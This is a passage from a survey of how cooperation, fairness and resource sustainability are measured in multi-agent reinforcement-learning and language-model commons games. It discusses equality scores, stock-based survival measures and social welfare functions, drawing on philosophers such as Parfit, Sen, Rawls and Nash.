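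These cases arise when agents can fine one another, as in the version of Harvest by Hughes and colleagues. Wei and colleagues used the same fines, and all their groups in Clean Up had negative returns at the start of training because agents that act at random fire the beam often. The agents soon learned to stop, so the scores after training are easier to trust than those from early episodes.

Adding a constant to make every return positive doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the constant. Adding 10 to returns of 10 and −8 gives 20 and 2, for a score of 0.59. Adding 100 instead gives a score of 0.96. The score is also undefined when every agent gets nothing, because the formula divides zero by zero. This happens in Clean Up if nobody cleans. The evaluator has to either count such a group as perfectly equal or leave it out of the average, and this choice can change the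 average a great deal if such groups are common. When penalties are common, it is safer to report the returns themselves or the gaps between them.

### The levelling-down objection

A better formula, or a second number reported with the first, might fix the faults described so far, but Parfit raised an objection to valuing equality at all. Suppose that agent 1 in D loses 53.3 of its 70. All four agents now have 16.7, and the equality score has risen from 0.67 to 1. One agent is much worse off and none is better off, so it is hard to see what has improved.

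Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1991) aimed this objection at people who think it is bad in itself for some to be worse off than others, a view he called telic egalitarianism. Gerald Lang's *Levelling down revisited* explains that this view seems to imply that the badness of inequality disappears however equality comes about, even when the better off lose what they have. Telic egalitarians therefore have to say that the change in D is an improvement in at least one respect, which Parfit thought many people would find absurd.

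The usual reply is that equality is one value among several. Moderate egalitarians agree that the change in D makes things worse overall, because the loss of 53.3 matters more than the gain in equality. They claim only that the change is better in one way. Parfit (2012) answered that a moral theory can be implausible because of what it counts as a reason, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable, so we should still ask whether levelling down is better in any way.

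The philosopher Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. He thinks it relies on the assumption that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He rejects this assumption with the example of an afterlife in which sinners do better than saints. Many people think there is something bad about that, even if no one would be better off under a different arrangement.

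If the moderate egalitarians are right, the equality score is reasonable to report, but only alongside the total. In D, the score rises while the total falls from 120 to 67. If Parfit is right, the rise in the score shouldn't count for anything. He proposed giving more weight to benefits the worse off their recipient is, whether or not anyone else has more. The lowest return is one simple measure based on this idea, and in the example it stays at 16.7. The choice between these views matters in practice mainly when equality rises because a rich agent loses, rather than because a poor agent gains. An equality score can't distinguish these cases, so you need the agents' returns to interpret a change in it.

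Parfit also described egalitarians who object to inequality only when it is unjust, and for them whether it is unjust depends on how it came about. They would treat the unequal returns in D as a reason to find out whether agent 1 had driven the others out of the orchard or had started next to more apples.

### Payoffs and work

Egalitarians also have to decide what should be equal. Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, pointed out that people who value equality can still disagree about what to equalize, and that making people equal in one thing often makes them unequal in another. In Clean Up, for example, two agents might eat the same number of apples but do unequal amounts of work, because only one of them ever cleans the river.

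Wei and colleagues measure how equally agents share the cleaning. They count how often each agent uses the cleaning action and put those counts, instead of the returns, into their version of the equality formula. A score of 1 means that the agents clean equally often, and 0 means that one agent does all the cleaning. They trained pairs of agents, with ten random seeds per method, in a harder version of Clean Up where the cleaning beam fails half the time.

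| How the agents learned | Total reward per step | Equality of reward | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From their own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 |
| From the pair's average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| With inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| With altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

With two agents, each of these scores is twice the share of the agent that has less, so an equality of reward of 0.06 means that one agent got only 3% of the reward on average.

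Agents with inequity aversion, a method from Hughes and colleagues, lose some reward whenever another agent has recently earned more or less than they have. In pairs of these agents, the poorer agent got 30% of the reward, but the agent that cleaned less did only 11% of the cleaning. Wei and colleagues explain that the method mainly made the free rider leave apples for the other agent and did little to make it clean more. Judged by equality of reward alone, these pairs would seem much closer to fair cooperation than they were.

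The pairs in the last row were the only ones that usually shared the cleaning. Each of these agents maximised a mixture of both agents' returns that rises more when the poorer agent gains. Both agents cleaned at least 50 times per 1,000-step episode in nine of the ten runs, compared with two for inequity aversion and none for the other methods. These pairs also earned the most reward. The pairs trained on their average reward cleaned almost as much in total but earned about 38% less per cleaning action. Sharing the work therefore went with higher productivity in this game, but that may not hold for larger groups or for games where agents get better at a task by specialising. In an easier version where the beam always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of the ten runs.

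Reporting equality of work next to equality of reward doesn't show whether the agents that work more also earn more. Suppose one agent does 90% of the cleaning and gets 90% of the apples, while the other does 10% of the cleaning and gets 10% of the apples. Both equality scores are 0.2. If the second agent gets 90% of the apples instead, both scores are still 0.2, although the first agent now does 90% of the cleaning for 10% of the apples. Many people would call the first arrangement fair and the second exploitative. In Clean Up the second is more likely, since an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning. Distinguishing them requires comparing each agent's reward with its own work.

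### Agents with unequal rewards or abilities

Sen's question becomes harder when agents get different amounts out of the same thing. In his lecture, he considers a disabled person who gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. To maximize total utility, a utilitarian would give the disabled person less money, because the other person benefits more from it. Sen thought this was backwards. Giving both the same income isn't obviously right either, since, as Sen also stressed, people with different needs can do different things with the same goods, and a disabled person may need more than others just to get about.

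*Fairness over Equality*, by Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), tests agents in this kind of situation. In one version of Harvest, five of the ten agents get a reward of 0.5 for each apple and the other five get 1.5. If the group has 1,000 apples to divide, the highest total reward, 1,500, comes from giving them all to the high-reward agents. If every agent gets 100 apples, the total reward is 1,000, but the low-reward agents have returns of 50 each and the others 150, so the equality score is 0.75. For a score of 1, the low-reward agents need 150 apples each and the others 50. Every agent then has a return of 75, and the total reward falls to 750.

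Demir and colleagues trained agents in this game with two existing methods that encourage equal returns. Under the first, inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind even when they behaved well, and the resulting penalty was so heavy that they stopped moving. The high-reward agents then collected the remaining apples. The second method penalises an agent when its reward is out of proportion to the average of the others'. Under this method, the low-reward agents learned to aim their time-out beams at the high-reward ones. Both kinds of agent fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. The low-reward agents had in effect learned to level down, since knocking out a richer agent narrows the gap without directly giving the poorer one any apples.

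In another version, all apples were worth the same, but the agents had unequal abilities because five had a wider beam. Inequity aversion improved returns compared with selfish learning but widened the gap between the two kinds of agent.

As a remedy, Demir and colleagues propose comparing each agent's reward with that agent's own range. They take the agent's recent, smoothed reward, subtract its lowest value so far in the episode, and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest values. An agent then scores 1 when it is doing as well as it has at any point in the episode, however small its rewards are. They also let the designer give some agents a stronger incentive to behave well, and let agents estimate how the others are doing from the agents they can see. With these changes, both kinds of agent in Harvest cooperated and the low-reward agents stopped singling out the high-reward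 ones. In a version of Coins with one low-reward and one high-reward agent, both learned to collect only their own coins, whereas selfish learners took every coin they could and averaged a return of about zero.

These results are good evidence that pushing agents towards equal returns can backfire when the agents differ. Whether the rescaled comparison is fairer depends on what the difference in rewards represents. If 0.5 and 1.5 are just different units for the same benefit, comparing the raw returns was a mistake and rescaling corrects it. But if the low-reward agents get less out of each apple, like the disabled person in Sen's example, rescaling removes from the comparison the disadvantage that Sen wanted to take into account.

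Demir and colleagues illustrate the difference with two prisoners, who can each cooperate with the other or betray them. One has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, one serves one year and the other six, but both score 0.67 after rescaling. The rescaling is meant to compare how well they behaved, and equal scores are sensible for that because both made the same choice, but it would be a strange way to compare how they fared, since one serves five years longer.

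The range also covers only what an agent has already experienced. If the others have kept an agent out of the orchard and it then finds a single apple, it is at the top of its range at that moment, even though an agent with free access would have found many more.

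## Measures of whether the shared resource lasts

The total and the equality score measure what agents have already collected, not how much of the resource is left. In the fishing game, for example, two groups of five might each start with a full lake of 100 tons. The first group catches 50 tons in each of two months, while the second catches all 100 tons in the first month. After two months, both groups have caught 100 tons, and both may have shared it equally. But the first group has a full lake and can keep catching 50 tons a month, while the second can never catch any more fish.

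Over a fixed period, destroying the resource can even produce a higher total reward than preserving it. Emptying the lake in the twelfth month, as in the 650-ton maximum, earns the group 50 tons more than holding back to the end, but leaves nothing for whoever fishes there next. Anyone who cares about those later users needs a separate measure. Some researchers infer the state of the resource from when agents collect their rewards, and others measure the stock directly.

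### The timing of rewards

Perolat and colleagues define the sustainability score as

S = E[(t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N]

where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i receives a positive reward. The idea is that a renewable resource has a stock (the apples now in the orchard) and a flow (the new apples that grow), and the flow depends on the stock. Agents that take too much early on reduce the later flow. Their rewards then bunch up near the start of the episode, and the score falls.

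In their experiment, the score did drop sharply at the worst point in training, when the agents had stripped the orchard by about step 500. It recovered later, largely because the agents were knocking one another out of play. But the score had also fallen steadily in the first phase of training, when apples were still plentiful. That earlier decline could have been a warning of the collapse, or the agents could simply have become quicker at finding apples.

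The timing of rewards can be a poor guide to the state of the stock, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and each agent collects one apple at each step when it harvests.

| When the agents harvest | Sustainability score | Orchard at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 100, no faster than regrowth | 50.5 | full |
| Steps 1 to 20, until nothing is left | 10.5 | empty |
| Steps 81 to 100, until nothing is left | 90.5 | empty |

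The score correctly ranks steady harvesting above early stripping, but it ranks waiting and then stripping the orchard highest of the three, because the formula has no term for the stock of apples. The score is a reasonable guide when agents harvest as fast as they can from the start, since their rewards then stop early only if the apples run out. That roughly describes the selfish learners in Perolat and colleagues' experiment, but it is a poor description of agents that can plan around the end of an episode.

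The score also does not measure how much an agent collects at each step. In the fishing game, agents that catch 1 ton every month for twelve months score 6.5, and so do agents that catch 10 tons every month. The score is undefined for an agent that collects nothing, because there are no time steps to average. If three agents harvest steadily for 100 steps and a fourth gets nothing, the group scores 50.5 if the researcher leaves out the fourth agent and 37.9 if they count it as zero. This difference is unrelated to the condition of the orchard. The score also grows with the length of the episode (steady harvesting over 1,000 steps gives 500.5), so researchers need to divide it by that length before comparing two games.

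### Measuring the stock in GovSim

Piatti and colleagues took several measures directly from the stock, h(t), which is the number of tons in the lake at the start of month t. Survival time is the last month in which h(t) is above the collapse level of 5 tons. Survival rate is the share of runs in which survival time reaches the maximum of 12 months.

Two further measures use a sustainability threshold, f(t), which is the most that the group can take in month t without leaving a smaller stock for month t + 1. Because the remaining fish double, the threshold is half of whatever is in the lake, or 50 tons when it is full. Efficiency compares the group's total catch with twelve months of taking 50 tons:

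efficiency = 1 − max(0, 600 − total catch) / 600

A group that catches 600 tons or more has an efficiency of 100%, while a group that empties the lake in the first month has an efficiency of 16.7%.

Over-usage is the number of individual catches above the threshold, divided by the number of agents times the survival time. But the threshold is a limit for the whole group, so the printed formula compares one agent's catch with 50 tons. Five agents who take 20 tons each would empty the lake with an over-usage of zero. Piatti and colleagues probably meant to compare each catch with an equal share of the limit, here 10 tons, which would make over-usage 100% in this example. Neither reading reproduces their published values. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents lasted exactly one month in every run. With five agents making one catch each, over-usage has to be a multiple of 20%, but the reported value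 is 35.7% every time. It seems safer to use these values for rough comparisons within the paper than to read them as shares of catches.

The next table applies the definitions to four imaginary groups of five agents, with over-usage measured against 10 tons per agent. The numbers come from the formulas, not from an experiment.

| What the agents do each month | Survival time | Efficiency | Equality score | Over-usage | Lake afterwards |
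|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10 tons | 12 | 100% | 1 | 0% | full |
| One takes 50, the others nothing | 12 | 100% | 0.2 | 20% | full |
| Nobody takes anything | 12 | 0% | undefined | 0% | full |
| Each takes 10, but 20 in month 12 | 12 | 100% | 1 | 8% | empty |

All four groups survive for twelve months, so they have the same survival time and survival rate. The group in which one agent takes everything has a low equality score, and the group that never fishes has low efficiency. The last group is the hardest to detect because it has a full lake at the start of month 12, so it counts as surviving, and its efficiency and equality are perfect. Only over-usage and the state of the lake afterwards show that it emptied the lake.

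Whether the fish survive may tell us little about how the agents that live off them are doing. A group could preserve its fish stock by sacrificing some of its members. Taking no fish would be admirable if the only goal were conservation, but agents that depend on fish for food would starve while the lake stayed full.

### What language models did

In the original experiments of 2024, Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions (the lake, the pasture and the river). Most models emptied the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all twelve months in 53% of its runs and for 9.3 months on average. Claude 3 Opus lasted all twelve months in 47% of its runs and GPT-4-turbo in 40%.

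The results for the lake alone show why survival should be reported with a second measure. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both survived all five runs, but GPT-4-turbo had an efficiency of 91% and GPT-4o only 59%. GPT-4o's agents gave up about two fifths of the fish they could have caught without harming the lake.

Piatti and colleagues then reminded the agents each month how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" In the lake version, the reminder raised GPT-4o's efficiency from 59% to 98%. The survival rate could not reflect this improvement because it was already 100%. Across the models, excluding cases that had already reached the maximum, the reminder added four months to the average survival time.

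With the reminder, the agents also don't have to do the arithmetic themselves, which suggests that many groups collapsed because their members couldn't work out the sustainable catch. Other results support this. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Differences in this skill accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models, so a short survival time in these experiments is weak evidence of greed.

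The better models overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk to each other. When a selfish agent joined a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33% and the average equality score fell from 0.94 to 0.72.

A newer model still ran the resource down when its agents couldn't talk. *Theory of Scene* reports 50 games in each version with Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from 2026. Its survival figure is evidently the share of the twelve months for which the resource lasted, so it isn't comparable with the 2024 survival rate. When agents had an ordinary prompt to reason and then act, the resource lasted 47% of the time in the lake version, 21% in the pasture and 12% in the river. When the prompt asked each agent to work out from its role and the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, these figures rose to 99%, 72% and 85%.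 The model was evidently capable of much more restraint than it showed by default.

Longer survival did not always bring a larger harvest. With this prompt, the pasture lasted 72% of the twelve months and gave a total of 254 units. With another prompt, which tells agents to reject any plan that rests on an arbitrary convention, the pasture lasted only half of the twelve months but gave 257 units.

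Twelve months is also a short test. *Theory of Scene* extends the game to 120 months, and by month 28 half of the river runs with the best prompt had ended. In a typical month the agents took almost exactly half of the resource, the sustainable amount, but the collapse came in a single month when they divided up all of it. If the chance of such a mistake were 3% a month, a group would survive twelve months about 69% of the time, but 120 months less than 3% of the time. A good score over a short run may mean only that a rare mistake hasn't happened yet.

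### Where the designer puts the collapse level

The collapse level of 5 tons in GovSim is a design choice. It doesn't follow from the growth rule, since the fish double at every level above it. A group could catch 90 tons in the first month and then 10 tons a month from a lake that never again holds more than 20. It would survive all twelve months, with an efficiency of 33%. With a collapse level of 25 tons, the same first catch would end the run, and the group's survival time would be 1.

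A collapse level is most informative when it marks a point from which the resource cannot recover. In GovSim, it marks such a point only because the rules forbid any catch below it. The lake with 20 tons is in poor condition, but three months without fishing would fill it again. Survival time does not distinguish this lake from a full one, and under a collapse level above 20 tons it would count the same as an empty one. Measuring how far the stock falls below a reference level, and for how long, avoids this all-or-nothing judgement.

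### Comparing a run with what was possible

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, take their reference level from the growth rule. In their simulation, four copies of one language model act as households that share an energy reserve. The reserve can hold 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts at 30. Each day it gains

r × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r is a growth rate. The gain is zero when the reserve is empty or full and greatest when it is half full, at rK/4. Heavy use also wears the reserve out, which lowers K.

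Each household needs 10 kWh at night and has 7.25 kWh to spare by day, so the four together are short by 11 kWh per round. They can draw on the reserve, cut some of their demand, or buy from the grid. Each household is prompted to keep its own electricity running for as long as possible. The prompt includes a warning that heavy drawing can reduce what the group has later, but no instruction to preserve the reserve. The households can't communicate and aren't told that the run ends after 24 rounds.

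Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compute a reserve gap. For each round, they take the reserve's shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level, or zero if there is no shortfall, and then average over the rounds. If the half-full level is 30 kWh and the reserve stands at 15 kWh for half of the rounds and at 30 or more for the rest, the gap is 0.25. A reserve that is always empty has a gap of 1.

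A gap shows that the reserve ran low, but the households may have had no better option. To check, the researchers searched for a single policy that would give the group the best service over time if all four households followed it. They did a second calculation for households that each consider only their own service. Both calculations discount later rounds. Service 12 rounds away counts for 54% as much as service now with a discount factor of 0.95, and 28% as much with a factor of 0.90.

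The researchers varied only the growth rate, which changes how the 11 kWh shortage compares with the reserve's maximum daily gain. They ran each model ten times in each condition.

| Average reserve gap | Demand 20% below greatest gain | Equal to it | 10% above | 20% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
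| Best shared policy (0.95) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested households (0.95) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested households (0.90) | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

All three models have a perfect survival score in the first column, but this is little evidence that they manage shared resources well. The reserve in that setting could replace everything the households needed, so the models didn't have to show restraint. When the growth rate fell, the same models with the same prompt drained the reserve. In the hardest condition, the reserve fell to practically nothing in 29 of the 30 runs. A test of restraint has to include a setting in which taking what you want would damage the resource.

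Whether a group appears to survive also depends on the length of the run. In the hardest condition, the reserve first ran out, on average, in round 14 for Grok-4.3, round 17 for Gemini and round 20 for GPT. Many of these groups would have looked like survivors in a twelve-round game, although they were already drawing more than the reserve could replace. The reserve gap shows the decline before the reserve is empty.

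The best shared policy has a gap of zero in every condition, which is enough to show that the depletion was avoidable, even though the search may have missed better policies. The search covered only simple policies, in which a household always contributes, saves and requests the same fractions.

It is less clear that the groups were worse off within the 24 rounds. In the hardest condition, the greatest possible gain is 9.17 kWh a round, so keeping the reserve half full means doing without about 1.8 kWh a round, or 44 kWh over the run. GPT's groups, which drained the reserve, bought only about 17 kWh from the grid, though they may also have switched off some demand. Much of the benefit of holding back may therefore come after the run, when an empty reserve no longer refills itself. The best shared policy reflects this later benefit because it is calculated without a final round.

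The last row of the table suggests that the models behaved like self-interested households with little concern for the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues caution that this describes the path of the reserve, not the models' reasoning, because poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same path. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no clear difference to the other two models.

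### Hundreds of agents

Most of these groups had four or five members, and restraint seems to get harder as groups grow. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 4 to 256 agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Calling a language model for every decision would be expensive at this scale, so they had each model write a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. They asked for "collective" strategies that favour the group and "selfish" strategies that favour the individual, and collected 512 of each from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for each of three games.

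One of the games has a common-pool resource and lasts 20 rounds. In each round, an agent takes either its full equal share of the stock or half of that share. The stock grows back completely if everyone takes half, but if everyone takes a full share, nothing is left to regrow.

Willis and colleagues score a group by its total reward, rescaled so that 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% the highest. In this game, the score comes close to measuring the stock. A low total can result from excessive caution in GovSim, but not here, because even the most restrained group takes half of the stock in each round. A low total here means that the stock was low for much of the game.

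When every strategy was collective, Claude and GPT did well at every group size. Gemini did well in groups of four with any mixture of strategies, but reached only about 50% in groups of 64, even when every strategy was collective.

The researchers also simulated 512 users who could copy one another. In each generation, the users played several games. Each user then compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to adopt that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

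| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users with a collective attitude | 56% | 19% |
| Rescaled total reward | 91% | 15% |

A score of 15% means that a group took about 2.4 times the full stock over 20 rounds, whereas a group that always held back would have taken 10 times. Willis and colleagues think small groups do better because some of them consist, by chance, entirely of collective strategies and earn so much that others copy them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of collective strategies, and a selfish user in it usually does better than the collective users around it.

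*Theory of Scene* points out that with 100 agents and a full lake, each agent's sustainable share is half a ton, but agents can only take whole tons. The lake lasts only if half of them take one ton and the other half take nothing, and agents that can't talk to each other have no easy way to decide who takes nothing.

These results probably don't carry over directly to the strongest current models. Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT Mini are all cheaper versions, and Willis and colleagues ran them with little reasoning effort. The agents also couldn't communicate or build reputations, which often help people manage a commons.

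### When agents know the end date

A group earns the highest total in Willis and colleagues' game by holding back for 19 rounds and then taking everything in the last. By their formula, a group that also holds back in the last round scores about 95%, so leaving the resource intact slightly lowers a group's score.

If agents know when the game ends and care only about their own rewards, it makes sense for them to empty the stock in the last round. *Theory of Scene* calls this optimal in the 120-month version of the lake. The agents with the best prompt kept the lake full until the end and then emptied it, while agents with two rival prompts depleted it earlier. Someone who saw only an empty lake after month 120 could not tell which had happened. A known end can also encourage overfishing in earlier months, because an agent that expects the others to empty the lake in month 12 has less reason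 to leave fish for them in month 11.

Hiding the end date removes this incentive. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did so, and Piatti and colleagues told their agents only to think of their income over "many months". Publishing the stock in every round also helps, because readers can see whether a collapse came early or at the very end.

Another option is to add the value of the remaining stock to the total, but somebody has to decide what a ton left in the lake is worth. In the fishing game, emptying the lake in the last month gains 50 tons of fish but gives up the 100 tons that would have remained in the lake. If a ton left in the lake is worth more than half a ton caught, a group that leaves the lake full scores higher.

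## Combining amount and distribution in one number

A total and an equality score don't by themselves rank A, where all four agents get 20, against B, where the total is 120 but agent 4 gets nothing. A researcher who chooses A has in effect decided that 40 more units of total reward aren't worth leaving one agent with nothing. A combined number makes this trade-off explicit, so other people can see it, argue with it, and check that the researcher applied the same one to every group. A program that learns how to run a group also needs a single number to maximise.

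In economics, a social welfare function turns a list of individual returns into one number for ranking outcomes. The total is the simplest example. Most others also depend on how the agents share the total, and they do not all rank A and B in the same order.

### The AI Economist

One popular rule multiplies the total by an equality score. Jaques and colleagues reported this product for their groups, and *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) made it the goal of a simulated government. In that simulation, four workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house earns its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each worker learns to maximise a utility that rises with its coins, with each extra coin adding less, and falls with its labour.

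An episode of 1,000 steps has ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the government sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end, it collects the tax and pays it back in equal shares. The government, also a learning program, observes the workers' coins and trades but not their skills. It learns to maximise equality times productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins. Every tax change affects which actions are worthwhile for the workers, so training both at once is unstable. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes under a cap that rose gradually from 10% to 100%.

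Without taxes, the workers specialised. The two least skilled gathered materials and sold them, while the most skilled mostly built houses. Incomes were very unequal. Taxes narrowed the gap but made work less rewarding, so total income fell.

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with no taxes, with the US federal rates of 2018, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Saez's formula computes tax rates from the distribution of incomes, how strongly incomes respond to taxes, and how much weight the government gives to people at each income level. Equality times productivity was 16% higher under the learned taxes than under the Saez taxes, which came second. Compared with no taxes, the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, which makes the product roughly 31% higher.

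The comparison with Saez was somewhat unfair because the researchers trained their government on the product but ran the Saez formula with weights inversely proportional to income, which is a different goal. In a revised version, *The AI Economist* (2021), Zheng, Trott and colleagues searched for the assumed income response that gave the formula its best score. They also changed other parts of the set-up. The learned taxes now had an advantage of 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten.

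Some of this advantage probably reflects a real weakness in the formula, which assumes that workers respond to taxes independently of one another. In the simulation, when the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled worker bought fewer materials. The workers who sold those materials then earned less, even though their incomes were too low to be taxed at the higher rate.

The revised version also used the workers' average utility as a goal, weighting each worker inversely to its income. The researchers call this goal utilitarian, although in 2020 they used that word for equal weights. The Saez taxes always did better than the US federal rates on this measure, but the federal rates often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. The choice of welfare function can therefore change which of these two tax systems ranks higher in the same simulation.

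A 2020 experiment with people gave a similar result. Zheng and colleagues paid online participants to play a simplified game in groups of four, under a fixed tax schedule taken from the simulation. This schedule did about as well as the Saez taxes on equality times productivity. It did significantly better than the Saez taxes and both other systems on weighted utility, which the researchers measured with a separate batch of participants.

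The product counts only coins, whereas weighted utility also subtracts labour. A worker who earns 100 coins with great effort therefore adds as much to the product as one who earns 100 coins easily.

### Later tax simulations

A journal version of *The AI Economist* appeared in 2022, and later simulations have made the economy larger and more realistic. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates up to 10,000 households and sets their starting wealth from a 2022 survey of American families. Its government can tax wealth and spending as well as income. It can pursue economic growth, low inequality, the sum of the households' utilities, or a combination of all three with explicit weights.

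Multiplying output by one minus the Gini coefficient can rank outcomes differently from adding up utilities. Mi and colleagues trained governments to maximise the sum of utilities for 100 households. The training method with the highest welfare scored 3,722, with an output per household of 2.8 million. Another method scored only 1,945 on welfare but had an output per household of 17 million. Wealth inequality was similar, with Gini coefficients of 0.48 and 0.52. The combined measure would therefore put the second method more than five times higher than the first, although the first had nearly twice the welfare.

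In their weighted goal, the same weight can also have a different effect when the number of households changes. The goal adds the rate of growth to a sum of utilities, and only the sum depends on the number of households. If every household has the same utility, the sum is 100 times as large with 10,000 households as with 100, so the same weight makes welfare count 100 times as much relative to growth.

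By 2025, researchers were also using language models in these simulations. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates up to 100 language-model agents, each with a persona, and uses a language model to set their taxes. The resulting tax schedules came close to those derived from Saez's theory, but all the results come from one small model and use US tax brackets. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that taxes set by a language model gave the best outcome of four systems, including the Saez formula, by raising equality with little loss of productivity.

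More realistic simulations make it easier to believe that a tax would have the predicted effects, but they can't determine how much productivity a gain in equality is worth.

### What equality times productivity rewards

With the plain equality score, the product is 80 × 1 = 80 for A and 120 × 2/3 = 80 for B, so the two outcomes tie. Zheng and colleagues multiply the Gini coefficient by N/(N − 1), as Wei and colleagues in effect do, so that the equality score is 0 when one agent has everything. This correction lowers B's equality score to 5/9 and its product to 66.7, below A's 80. The 2020 text once describes equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, but the formulas in both versions include the correction.

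The reason for the difference is easier to see if we divide the product by the number of agents, which gives the mean return times the equality score (one minus the Gini coefficient). If we draw two agents at random and record the smaller of their two returns, the average over all possible draws equals this number.

This holds because the smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. Averaged over all draws, the first term is the mean return. The second term is half the average gap, which by definition equals the mean return times the Gini coefficient.

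The plain version allows the same agent to be drawn twice. In B, this gives 16 equally likely draws. The smaller return is 0 in seven of them, 30 in five, 40 in three and 50 in one, for an average of 20. The corrected version requires two different agents, which leaves six possible pairs. The smaller return is 0 in three of them, 30 in two and 40 in one, for an average of 16.7. Multiplying each average by the number of agents, four, gives 80 and 66.7 again.

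In the corrected version, the richest agent's return is never the smaller of the two, so it doesn't count. If agent 1 in B had 500 instead of 50, the corrected product would still be 66.7, while the plain product would rise from 80 to 192.5. The levelling down in outcome D, where agent 1's return falls from 70 to the 16.7 that the others have, doesn't change the corrected product either. It stays at 66.7, while the plain product falls from 80 to 66.7, so under the plain product the change counts as a loss.

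A government that maximises the corrected product therefore has reason to leave the richest worker coins only because that worker might otherwise build less and buy less from the others. This is a much stronger ethical position than the phrase "equality times productivity" suggests, and Zheng and colleagues may not have intended it. The corrected and uncorrected products differ less in large groups, and with 100 agents the correction raises the Gini coefficient by only 1%.

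Sen gave a justification for this kind of measure in *Real National Income* (1976). He proposed weighting each person's income by their rank, so that in a group of four the poorest has a weight of 4, the next poorest 3, then 2, and the richest 1. In a large population, the weighted average is very close to mean income times one minus the Gini coefficient. In a group of four, it is 22 for B and 20 for A. Three versions of nearly the same idea thus give B 16.7, 20 and 22, which are respectively below, level with and above A.

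The product also implicitly weights equality against productivity, because it gives them the same exponent. Someone who cares less about equality could multiply the total by the square root of the equality score. With the plain score, this gives B 98 and leaves A at 80. Someone who cares more about equality could square the score, which gives B 53 and also leaves A at 80.

### The lowest return

Another rule ranks groups by the return of their worst-off member, which is 20 in A, 0 in B and 2 in C. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for giving priority to the worst off. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that inequalities in a society's basic institutions are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to its least advantaged members.

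Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing who in it they would be. Harsanyi had used a similar idea to defend average utility, by giving the chooser an equal chance of being anyone. Rawls thought that the choosers would have no basis for assigning such probabilities and that some positions would be intolerable, so they would protect themselves against the worst one. This argument is strong when a return of 0 means that a household has no food, but much weaker when it means a slow day for a delivery robot.

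The main objection to ranking outcomes by the lowest return is that it leaves out the other agents' returns. It ranks A above an outcome with returns of 19, 100, 100 and 100, although one agent would lose 1 and the other three would each gain 80. In the fishing game, five greedy agents who empty the lake in the first month get 20 tons each. If only two of them fish, the lake lasts all year and those two get 240 tons each. The rule ranks the first outcome higher because the other three agents get nothing in the second.

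In a related objection, Harsanyi argued in 1975 that someone who always guards against the worst outcome would have to turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. Rawls had replied to this kind of criticism in 1974 by saying that his principle was not meant for small-scale decisions. Anyone who applies it to four agents in an orchard therefore needs to argue separately that it suits such a small case.

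A refinement called leximin compares the second-lowest returns when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on. It ranks B above a group in which everybody gets nothing, even though the two tie on their lowest return. But it still ranks A above the outcome with returns of 19, 100, 100 and 100.

### Nash welfare

Nash welfare is a compromise between the total return and the lowest individual return. It is the geometric mean of the agents' returns, which for four agents is the fourth root of their product. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash argued that two rational bargainers would maximise the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal.

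Under Nash welfare, A scores 20, B scores 0 and C scores 2, the same as with the lowest return. The two rules can differ when every agent gets something. If three agents get 30 and the fourth gets 10, the lowest return ranks this below A, but Nash welfare is 22.8, above A's 20. Nash welfare depends on proportional changes in returns. Compared with A, halving the fourth agent's return multiplies the product by 0.5, while raising the other three by half multiplies it by about 3.4.

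Because only proportions matter, Nash welfare doesn't require the agents' rewards to share a unit, so it avoids the rescaling objection to total reward. Multiplying agent 4's rewards by four raises Nash welfare by the same factor in every outcome, so the ranking stays the same.

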